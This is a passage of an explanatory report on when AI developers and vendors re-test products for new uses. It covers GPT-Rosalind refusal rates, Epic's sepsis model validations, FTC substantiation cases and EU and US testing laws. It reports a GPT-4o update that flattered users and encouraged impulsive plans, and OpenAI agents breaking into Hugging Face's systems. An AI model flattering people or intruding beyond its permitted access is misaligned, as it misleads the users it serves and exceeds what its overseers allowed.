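OpenAI's biology product, GPT-Rosalind, shows how two versions of one product can call for different evidence. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) explains that OpenAI made this version by further training its general model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave no new results for abilities outside biology, because those were comparable to GPT-5.5's and both models had received the same safety training. This argument from similarity resembles the mechanistic arguments that Kim describes for off-label medicine. It's plausible for a small amount of extra training, but the BERT experiment is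 a reason to check such claims.

Its successor, GPT-Rosalind-6, came out on 30 October 2026 and is the opposite case. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model has exactly the same weights (the numbers learned in training) as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did no further training and changed only which questions the model refuses and who can use it. It still ran new tests and published them in an addendum, though it could have argued that Astra's card already covered the model.

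On a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and Astra refused 29.2%. Rosalind's final answers, each the most common of 32 attempts, were right 78.3% of the time, compared with 63.3% for Astra. The two models have the same weights, so Rosalind almost certainly scored higher because it withheld less, not because it had more knowledge of biology. Astra's score fairly described what Astra's users could get, but it would have understated what Rosalind's users could get.

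OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate how much ability the safety training might be hiding. The score was 85%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. Rosalind passed the High mark on three of four such tests. OpenAI kept its rating at High, but the re-test measured how much ability the looser refusals made available.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes tests of usefulness as well as tests of danger. According to Infobae, the model scored 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, up from 28.9% for version 5.5, and 61.3% on tasks from working scientists, up from 44.0%. OpenAI produced these results itself, at the highest level of reasoning effort it tried, and it ran a genomics test in a different set-up from the one customers use. The figures also serve as advertising. GPT-Rosalind's customers include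 Amgen and Moderna, and OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) announced that published prices would take effect on 5 October.

OpenAI handles some of the remaining risk through its conditions of access. An organisation must show a legitimate life-science purpose and good controls, and a qualified person must review the model's output before it informs an experiment, a publication or an important decision. This is sensible, but it makes customers responsible for catching errors, and tests of the model alone can't measure how well customers will catch them.

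On the same day, OpenAI corrected a figure in Astra's card. The testing organisation SecureBio had measured Astra at 61.6% on a biology test with web search, while the models in the comparison had no search. Without search, Astra scored 59.2%, a small difference that came from a single tool.

### Re-testing for people in distress

OpenAI has also re-tested for a use that users adopted on their own. Many people talk to ChatGPT about their mental health, a use that no safety framework treats as a trigger for re-testing. On 3 October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental-health experts, the company changed the default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the change cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. OpenAI built new sets of test conversations for this use and ran both the August and new versions on them.

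The addendum appeared on 27 October, 24 days after the new model reached users. The company may have had the results before release, but nobody outside it could examine them during those 24 days.

In the GPT-5.1 system card the following month, OpenAI reported two kinds of result on mental health and emotional reliance. Offline tests approximated a worst case by using very long, difficult conversations in which earlier models had responded badly. Live measurements estimated how often problems occurred among real users. The results can differ, since a model may fail in a worst-case conversation that almost never happens, or pass the offline tests and still do widespread minor harm.

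Such tests are easy to design badly. Business Standard describes a paper that Anthropic published in November 2026 on weaknesses in safety evaluations. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, yet a person in danger may need a kind reply and directions to human help. Anthropic also warns that a model may refuse a harmful request at first but give in several messages later. Anthropic recommends simulating whole conversations and failing the model if it responds badly at any point.

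### Reviews at each stage

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safety reviews for three stages. A model begins in research, where OpenAI confines it to isolated environments. It may then move to internal deployment, where staff use it for real work, and later to external deployment. It has to pass a review before each move, so a change of setting prompts a new check even when the model hasn't changed.

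The reviews followed a failure in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and accepted significant costs and delays to its research. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

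Outside pressure and the company's own interests may both explain this spending. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked its new outside assessments to its promises in a White House accord. The assessors will study whether OpenAI's models act against their developers' intentions and whether its controls would detect it. These questions are important, but they concern dangers that OpenAI had just experienced itself.

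The stage reviews also depend on a decision by OpenAI. Once a model is on general release, it doesn't move to another stage when a user switches from asking for recipes to asking about a custody dispute.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of a missing test involves this kind of drift. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and encouraged some of their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

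In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. The update had done well in the company's standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, so it had no test result to weigh against the favourable ones, and it released the update.

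OpenAI had published guidelines saying its models should avoid sycophancy, but it hadn't turned them into a test that could stop a release. It also acknowledged that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. This change in use made an old fault more dangerous, because flattery can do far more harm to somebody deciding whether to stop taking medication than to somebody who wants help with a spreadsheet.

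The update also shows how customer satisfaction and revenue can mislead developers about safety. Part of the new training relied on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI concluded that this had weakened the influences holding sycophancy in check. Because people often enjoy being agreed with, a product that flatters them may bring in more revenue than a safer one, at least until the flattery becomes obvious.

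OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its deployment tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. When it changed ChatGPT's default model again in August 2026, it published *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) the same day. That card distinguishes the August versions in ordinary chats from the July versions that Codex users still had, although both have the same names.

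### Late and missing cards

Other omissions are in what developers publish, and in those cases it is much harder to tell whether a test was missing. TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) that OpenAI didn't plan a system card for GPT-4.1 because it wasn't a frontier model. OpenAI later published some of the model's safety scores elsewhere. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental and said it had already done safety testing.

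xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. In between, researchers at rival companies criticised it for releasing no safety results. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. The later card did contain such results, which is a good reason not to treat a missing document as a missing test. But a card that comes six weeks late can't help a customer who has to choose a product on the first day.

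Speed may affect the tests as well as the paperwork. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from 2025 that OpenAI had sharply shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of the company's preparedness work, thought automation had helped it find a good balance. Automated tests are easy to repeat, but the GPT-4o update passed its automated tests, and the people who had doubts about it relied on their own impressions.

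### Why some new uses got a test

OpenAI appears among both the good and the bad examples, so a company's character can't fully explain the difference. Whether there was a launch explains more. ChatGPT agent and GPT-Rosalind-6 each had a name, a release date and staff who had to approve the product. Use for personal advice had none of these because it grew within a product that was already on sale. But GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were launches too, so a launch doesn't guarantee a timely report.

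Developers also have more reason to re-evaluate a model when the new use involves a danger covered by their own framework. Rosalind's looser refusals affected a safeguard against biological weapons, so OpenAI had a reason under its own rules to test again. OpenAI decided against a system card for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Written policies seem to lead developers to do more in some cases and less in others, even where no law enforces them.

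Buyers can give developers a reason to test when the framework doesn't. A drug company deciding whether to pay for a biology model will want to know how well it does biology, and a cautious one will also ask about misuse. But people who confide in a free chatbot don't ask for a validation study. OpenAI published its tests on emotional support after a public embarrassment and the first lawsuits over chatbots and suicide. The timing suggests that pressure helped, but the company had already been working on user distress and might have published the tests anyway.

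These few cases come mostly from the developer that publishes the most documents about individual products, and they can't include tests that companies kept private. The comparison therefore offers better clues about what makes developers publish re-tests than about how often they run them.

OpenAI's live measurements suggest a way to catch uses that arise without a product launch. A developer could track the subjects people ask about and start designing a test once a sensitive one, such as legal advice, reached perhaps 1% of conversations. None of the three frameworks has such a trigger. The tracking would cost money and raise privacy questions. It would also create a dated record of when the developer knew about the use, which is useful for safety but could be used against the developer in a lawsuit.

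## How third-party reports and marketing claims stand in for new tests

Customers who want to use an AI system for something new often ask for evidence that it will work. If nobody has studied the new use, the seller can offer evidence about a similar one. It might cite the model's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), an academic study, another customer's pilot, or an audit it commissioned.

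Suppose a hospital has software that summarises medical notes for doctors, and wants to use it to tell patients how to take their medicines. The seller replies that the underlying model did well on a medical exam, that a university found its summaries accurate, and that nurses at another hospital liked it. All of this may be true, but the seller hasn't said that patients will get the right doses. The hospital infers this from the reply, and neither side pays for a study of the new use.

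In the earlier formula, the seller gets some of the revenue a good result would bring (V) without paying for the test (C) or risking a bad result. This works only if buyers don't run their own tests, and many don't. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, note that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without validating them first.

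Relying on somebody else's evidence is often reasonable, since nobody could re-test every product for every customer. But a buyer should check for five problems:

- The study may have tested a different version of the product, or the same version with different settings.
- It may have measured a different task. Summarising notes for a doctor is not the same as advising a patient.
- It may have involved different people, such as younger patients or students at one university.
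- The seller may have picked the favourable studies. If twenty hospitals run small pilots of a tool that does nothing, a few will probably see an improvement by luck, and a brochure can mention only those.
- The evaluator may have depended on the developer for money or access, and may have accepted limits on what it could test or publish.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals want early warning of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest supplier of patient-record software to US hospitals, released a model that gave each patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that Epic built the model using data from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

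Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. This common measure of accuracy is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's sepsis prediction model before anyone published an independent test of it. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* quotes the Michigan researchers' complaint that little information about its performance was public. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* notes that some customers had reported success with it. A hospital considering the model could therefore find both a performance figure and a recommendation.

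Wong, Otles and colleagues then checked the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert setting they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, identifying only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time.

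University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that, to calculate its figure, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and counted it as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that meant little to hospitals or patients. Epic had measured how well the model predicted the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it, but hospitals wanted an earlier warning.

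Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that in a later Michigan study, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model did better at a stage when doctors had often already noticed the problem. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, thought some of the data the model used might reflect doctors' own suspicions.

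The model's AUROC also varied by hospital, from 0.54 to 0.72 in a study of nine hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the 2021 findings, arguing that the researchers had set the alert threshold too low. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more patients with sepsis, and it would not have changed the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

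In August 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model. It used a different kind of model, which hospitals could retrain on their own patients' data, and adopted an international definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun this work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. If so, the published study didn't prompt the new version, though it may have influenced it. Epic also said that Sepsis-3 hadn't existed when it developed the first model. Sepsis-3 dates from 2016, which is later than the data Epic used to develop that model but two years before Epic released it.

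### Epic's figures and outside tests in 2026

Other Epic tools besides the sepsis model did worse in outside tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients. The table shows the five tools with at least two outside studies.

| What the tool predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Average AUROC in outside studies | Outside studies |
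|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

Epic's figure for deterioration held up well, and its readmission figure was only slightly too high. Part of the large gap for end-of-life care probably comes from which patients were studied. Two of the three studies included only cancer patients, whose risks are harder to tell apart because most of them are seriously ill. The third, with more than 215,000 older adults, found an AUROC of 0.82, closer to Epic's figure but still below it.

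Results also vary widely between hospitals. Patel and colleagues warn that unfavourable studies may be less likely to appear in journals, in which case the true averages would be even lower.

Epic replied that most of these studies had tested its older models. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Epic's current sepsis model "was independently validated across four health systems" in a 2026 study. This claim is accurate, which makes it a good one to check against the checklist. In the study Epic cited, Wong, Currey and colleagues examined 227,091 hospital encounters and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's own figures for the new version were 0.83 to 0.86.

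The claim covers only the second version, though. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using it, while more than 100 still used the first. All four health systems in the study had retrained the model on their own patients, so the researchers couldn't say how well it works without this step. Epic recommends retraining on at least 35,000 encounters, which is five years of records for a small hospital with 7,000 a year.

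The task was closer to what hospitals want, because the researchers excluded predictions made after patients met the criteria for sepsis. But the model can't make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the study also left out patients who developed sepsis before then. This second exclusion removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. With the alert set to catch 60% of the remaining cases, the model would give a useful warning for only about 42% of all patients with sepsis. Depending on the health system, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The study didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

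The patients came from university hospitals, community hospitals and a hospital that serves many poorer patients. Results varied across this broad mix. The AUROC was 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where most sepsis began in the emergency department, and 0.82 at Michigan, which treats more complicated cases. A specialist hospital should therefore expect a result closer to Michigan's.

Epic had little opportunity to choose a favourable study of the new version, because Patel and colleagues had found only one other published outside test of it. Results for the old version, by contrast, ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, so anyone selling that version could have truthfully quoted the 0.83.

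The evaluators worked at hospitals that use Epic's software, but they were unlikely to favor Epic, since Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh had both worked on the critical 2021 study. A more serious concern is that the new model was already sending alerts during the test. If an alert prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient could become more likely to count as a sepsis case, making the model look more accurate. The researchers acknowledge this but found that recorded sepsis rates hadn't changed.

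Epic also rightly advises customers to validate its models locally. Its statement should reassure a hospital that has retrained the second version and treats similar patients, but it contains very little information for a hospital still using the first version.

Other models have had mixed results in new settings. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) found that a sepsis model for children was less accurate in two emergency departments than its vendor had reported. The model may still have helped. Children received fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average after the departments introduced it, but the study compared different periods, so other changes may have contributed. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University, in a community health system and found AUROCs from 0.906 to 0.960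 across four sites.

### When regulators ask for the evidence

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead their customers. Its substantiation rule requires a company to have evidence for a claim before making it, so a company that makes a claim without evidence breaks the rule even if the claim turns out to be true.

Workado's AI detector is a clear case of a product put to a new use without being tested for it. Workado advertised that it could tell human writing from AI writing with 98% accuracy across all types of text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), its model had learned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy. On AI-generated text that wasn't academic, the detector was right about 53% of the time. A test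 on a few hundred advertisements and blog posts would probably have exposed the problem.

The order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. Workado must keep that evidence and tell eligible customers about the settlement. The proposed terms, which were to last 20 years, also required it to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim.

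Evolv Technologies sold AI security scanners to schools. The FTC sued over its claims that the scanners detected all weapons, ignored harmless items such as laptops, were more accurate than metal detectors, and cut staffing costs by 70% (ConsumerAffairs, *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*). The FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife later used in a school stabbing, and had often raised false alarms over harmless items. The settlement banned unsupported claims about detecting weapons and let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) supported the settlement and described the claims as allegedly false or unsubstantiated.

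IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias" and was among the most accurate on the market. The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for either claim. IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that the images came from about 100,000 people. Tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had also undermined its claims about accuracy and bias. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech's Unbacked Claims* (2024) says that IntelliVision may now claim a lack of bias only if it can show "competent and reliable testing". The order lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*.

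The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, used state consumer law against Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts clinical notes. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the software. Pieces advertised that its "severe hallucination rate", the rate at which the software invented something seriously wrong, was less than one in 100,000.

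A rate that low is hard to prove. Even if doctors checked 300,000 summaries and found no severe errors, the true rate could still plausibly be one in 100,000. At five minutes each, the checks would take 25,000 hours. The rate also means little unless a buyer knows what counts as severe and whether Pieces counted errors per summary or per sentence.

Texas called the figures "likely inaccurate". Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its rate was correct. The settlement carried no financial penalty. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that Pieces must either disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. The agreement runs for five years, though Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the state could end it after one.

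All four companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. It's still unclear how much evidence an AI company needs. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell expects regulators to look for information about how the company trained and tested its model.

### How a company can avoid the test by saying less

The duty to substantiate advertising claims gives a company a reason to test a new use before advertising it. But the duty applies only to claims the company makes, so it can also avoid the test by dropping the claim. Workado could comply by deleting "98 percent" from its website, and still sell the same detector. IntelliVision could stop mentioning bias. A company that never mentions medical advice has no claim about it to substantiate, even if thousands of its users ask for such advice.

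Third-party reports make this easier. A seller could link to a hospital's favourable study, describe it accurately, and let other hospitals infer that they'll get the same result. A regulator would find that harder to object to than a false number on a website.

But saying less can reduce sales, because numbers help sell products. A company that has run a good study can advertise the result, while an honest competitor without one can't. The rule therefore makes testing more valuable where buyers compare figures. It has little effect where buyers don't ask for figures, and none on uses that spread among customers without being advertised.

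Enforcement also comes late. Some of the schools covered by Evolv's settlement had signed their contracts more than two and a half years earlier. If a company expects to sell for several years before anyone checks its claims, and then to have to change only its advertising, the threat of an order may not persuade it to pay for a study.

### What outside evaluators can and can't do

Outside evaluators can ask questions that a developer has little reason to ask. The Michigan researchers didn't need to sell the sepsis model, so they could test whether doctors learned anything new from it. Outsiders can also compare many sites. The studies in Patel and colleagues' review covered 34 in total, while Epic's own sepsis figures came from three. Outside testing costs the developer very little, so a small company can benefit from tests it couldn't afford to run.

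Outsiders find faults that developers miss, as they did with ChatGPT Health's advice in emergencies. They can also confirm that a product is good. Hospitals have more reason to believe Epic's figures for the second sepsis model now that outsiders have found similar figures. If developers knew that a competent outsider would soon test each new use, they would have a stronger reason to test it first.

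That expectation isn't realistic yet, partly because access is limited. The documents that Patel and colleagues cite for Epic's accuracy figures require an institutional login, and researchers could test the models only at hospitals that already used them. A researcher without a hospital's records couldn't repeat the work. A developer that controls access can also refuse it to critics, or require researchers to show it their results first.

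Someone also has to pay for the evaluation. An evaluator paid by the developer can be less independent, while a hospital that pays for its own study bears the whole cost of work that helps every other customer. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a new model silently at first, recording its predictions without showing them to doctors, and to budget for monitoring afterwards. This is good advice, but a small hospital may not have enough staff to follow it.

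In *How to seize the growing opportunities of AI and technology ahead* (2026), Jennifer Dixon writes that formal research in Britain's National Health Service is generally done well, if not always quickly or cheaply, but that the quality of cheaper local evaluations is very mixed. Dixon runs the Health Foundation, a British health charity, and sits on a national commission on regulating medical AI. She warns that because many local evaluations are weak, there are often "strong incentives to overclaim the results."

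The children's sepsis study shows how easily this could happen. Before the departments introduced the model, 45 of 741 children with sepsis died within 30 days, compared with 52 of 1,114 afterwards. A press release could say that the death rate fell by almost a quarter. The researchers said the difference wasn't statistically significant, so it could easily have been chance. A hospital manager who had argued for buying the software, or a vendor seeking customers, would have less reason to mention that. Dixon wants the health service to strengthen and standardise these evaluations, which would make such omissions easier to spot.

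Outsiders also tend to study famous products, as Reuel and colleagues found with general-purpose models. Epic supplies about four in ten US hospitals, yet Patel and colleagues found only one outside study each for its intensive-care and emergency-admission models. A specialist product with few customers may never be studied. Outside studies can also come late. The first large study of Epic's second sepsis model across several health systems came out three and a half years after the model's release.

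Even a prompt and independent study may not describe the system a customer is using. Two hospitals that both use Epic's second sepsis model may have retrained it on different patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients with sepsis.

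Chatbot developers can change the model, its instructions and its filters on their own servers without changing the product's name. A developer could give auditors and customers a dated record of each version, or let an auditor repeat a sample of the tests on the live service. Without something like this, a customer who reads a favourable audit has to trust that the developer hasn't changed the system since.

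## Laws that require testing again

Suppose a developer sells a general-purpose chatbot for writing and research, then starts advertising it to employers for screening job applicants. The model hasn't changed, but nobody has checked whether it treats applicants fairly. It might, for example, mark people down for a gap in employment that was maternity leave.

The developer could test for this by submitting pairs of CVs identical except for one detail, such as the applicant's name or a career break, and comparing the scores. European law will soon require testing for this use because the purpose has changed. The new American state laws on advanced AI mostly depend on whether the model has changed, so the advertising campaign wouldn't trigger them.

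The table compares the main laws. The EU AI Act appears twice because it has separate rules for AI systems, such as finished chatbots, and for the general-purpose models inside them.

| Law | What triggers a duty | Who must act | Test or report | Who checks | Maximum penalty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A high-risk purpose, or a substantial modification of a high-risk system | The provider, including a company that gives a system a high-risk purpose | Tests and a conformity assessment | For hiring tools, the provider; authorities can inspect later | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | December 2027 or August 2028 |
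| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | A new model or, under the Code of Practice, a material change in its abilities, tools or use | The model's developer | Tests and a report, on systemic risks | European Commission | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | The model's developer | A report; the developer's own framework sets the tests | Attorney General | $1m per violation | January 2026 |
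| New York RAISE Act | A new or substantially modified frontier model | The model's developer | A report | Attorney General | $1m for a first violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | A new or substantially modified frontier model; audits every year | The model's developer | A report and an audit | Independent auditor and Attorney General | $1m, then $3m for later violations | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
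| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing a developer does | Auditors and a state agency | Neither | State agency | Loss of an auditor's official status | 2028 and 2029 |
| White House accord | No change of use reported | Six companies that signed | Internal controls and an outside audit | Outside auditor | None | September 2026 |

### How an advertisement can trigger a test

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest duties for high-risk systems, which include systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Intended purpose includes uses specified in sales material as well as instructions, so a developer can make an ordinary chatbot a high-risk system by advertising it for a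 high-risk use.

Once the rules apply, the developer would have to test the chatbot before selling it for hiring, using measures and pass marks it had set in advance to suit that purpose. It would also have to check its data for bias, keep technical records and make sure people could oversee the system. It would then carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the product meets the Act's requirements.

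For hiring tools, the provider does this assessment itself, and no outside body has to approve the product before it goes on sale. The Act therefore requires the developer to re-evaluate the chatbot but lets the developer decide whether it has passed, though an authority could examine the records later and disagree.

The Act exempts some systems in high-risk areas if they do only a narrow procedural task. A tool that puts CVs into a standard layout might qualify, but one that scores applicants wouldn't, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people. Like the FDA's rules on intended use, the exemption gives a company a reason to describe its product modestly. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and these may clarify the boundary.

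The chatbot in the example would need its first conformity assessment, because nobody had assessed it as a high-risk system. The rule on substantial modification applies to systems that have already had one. It requires a new assessment if a change the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment affects the system's compliance, or if the system's intended purpose changes. If the developer later advertised its screening tool for deciding which employees to promote, the tool would need a new assessment even if the model stayed the same.

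If a system keeps learning after release, its provider can avoid repeated assessments by describing the expected changes in advance. This exemption doesn't cover a new purpose, and neither do the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

### When another company changes the purpose

If the developer never mentions hiring, but an application builder connects the chatbot to a recruitment website and sells the combination as a screening tool, Article 25 of the Act makes the builder the provider of a high-risk system (amended text on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*). The builder must then test the system, and the developer no longer counts as its provider.

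The builder may not be able to look inside the model, so Article 25 requires the original provider to help. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, specifies that the provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give the builder access for testing. These requirements should also make it harder for a developer to leave all the safety work to builders, which is the danger in Laufer and colleagues' economic model.

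However, a developer can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption is fair to a developer that really doesn't want employers to use its chatbot for hiring, but it also benefits one that bans the use in its terms of service and is still willing to sell to recruitment firms.

Another part of Article 25 may limit this escape. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers, including AI model suppliers, about the information and access the provider needs. A builder could refuse to buy from a developer that won't sign one. But a builder that had ignored the developer's ban would be in a weak position to demand help.

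The hardest case is an employer that pastes 200 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best ten. Article 25 also applies to deployers, so the employer may have changed the system's intended purpose and become its provider. A small firm with no AI specialists would then have the same duties as a software company, probably without realising it. Arguably, though, the employer has only misused the product, since the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider says. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study by a Brussels think tank, notes that the intended purpose and risk category of a general-purpose system can be difficult to determine. Either way, an authority would struggle to detect such a use.

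The rules also don't define exactly when a model becomes a system. If the developer advertised only access to its model, and employers had to build their own software around it, the developer could argue that it had supplied only a model and that the employers had created the hiring system. That argument would be much weaker if the developer supplied a ready-made page for uploading CVs.

### The postponed European dates

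These duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Omnibus delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including hiring, education and credit, as National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own European safety laws, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A stroke-triage tool would normally fall under the later date.

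The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. A developer that launched its hiring product in November 2026 and kept the design unchanged could avoid the duties for some time after December 2027. AI companies replace their models often, and a new model could well count as a significant change. But the exemption gives companies some reason to launch before the deadline and to delay redesigns afterwards, including ones that might make the product safer.

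### Rules for the model itself

Developers of the underlying models have had separate duties under European law since August 2025. All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give certain information to companies that build on their models. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them for systemic risks, which are serious harms that could spread widely because of a model's abilities or reach. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

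The Commission's Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. A developer that signs it gives the Commission's AI Office a model report, which describes the model and explains why its systemic risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has good reason to think that this explanation no longer holds. The Code's examples include new access to tools and material changes in the model's abilities or in how people use it. For its most capable models, the developer must also provide an update at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when the model hasn't changed.

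If the developer chooses to make such a change, it has to finish the new risk assessment before putting the changed model on the market. This rule comes closer to requiring reassessment for new uses than anything in the companies' own safety frameworks, because a change in use can trigger it even if the model stays the same.

The example probably still wouldn't trigger an update. An unfair screening tool isn't one of the four dangers the Code always requires developers to assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Signatories also have to consider other possible systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. An update could therefore be required if thousands of employers relied on the same model and it rejected the same kinds of people everywhere, but a first advertising campaign would rarely have that effect.

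A builder that adapts a model can become responsible for it as a new model, but this is uncommon. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* cites the Commission's July 2025 guidance, which uses the rule of thumb that a builder becomes the provider of a modified model if its extra training used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Advertising the model to employers involves no extra training, so it doesn't meet this threshold.

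The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the Omnibus did not change the Act's general start date. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. It can also supervise a finished system if the same company built the system and the model, as in the example. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

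### The American frontier laws

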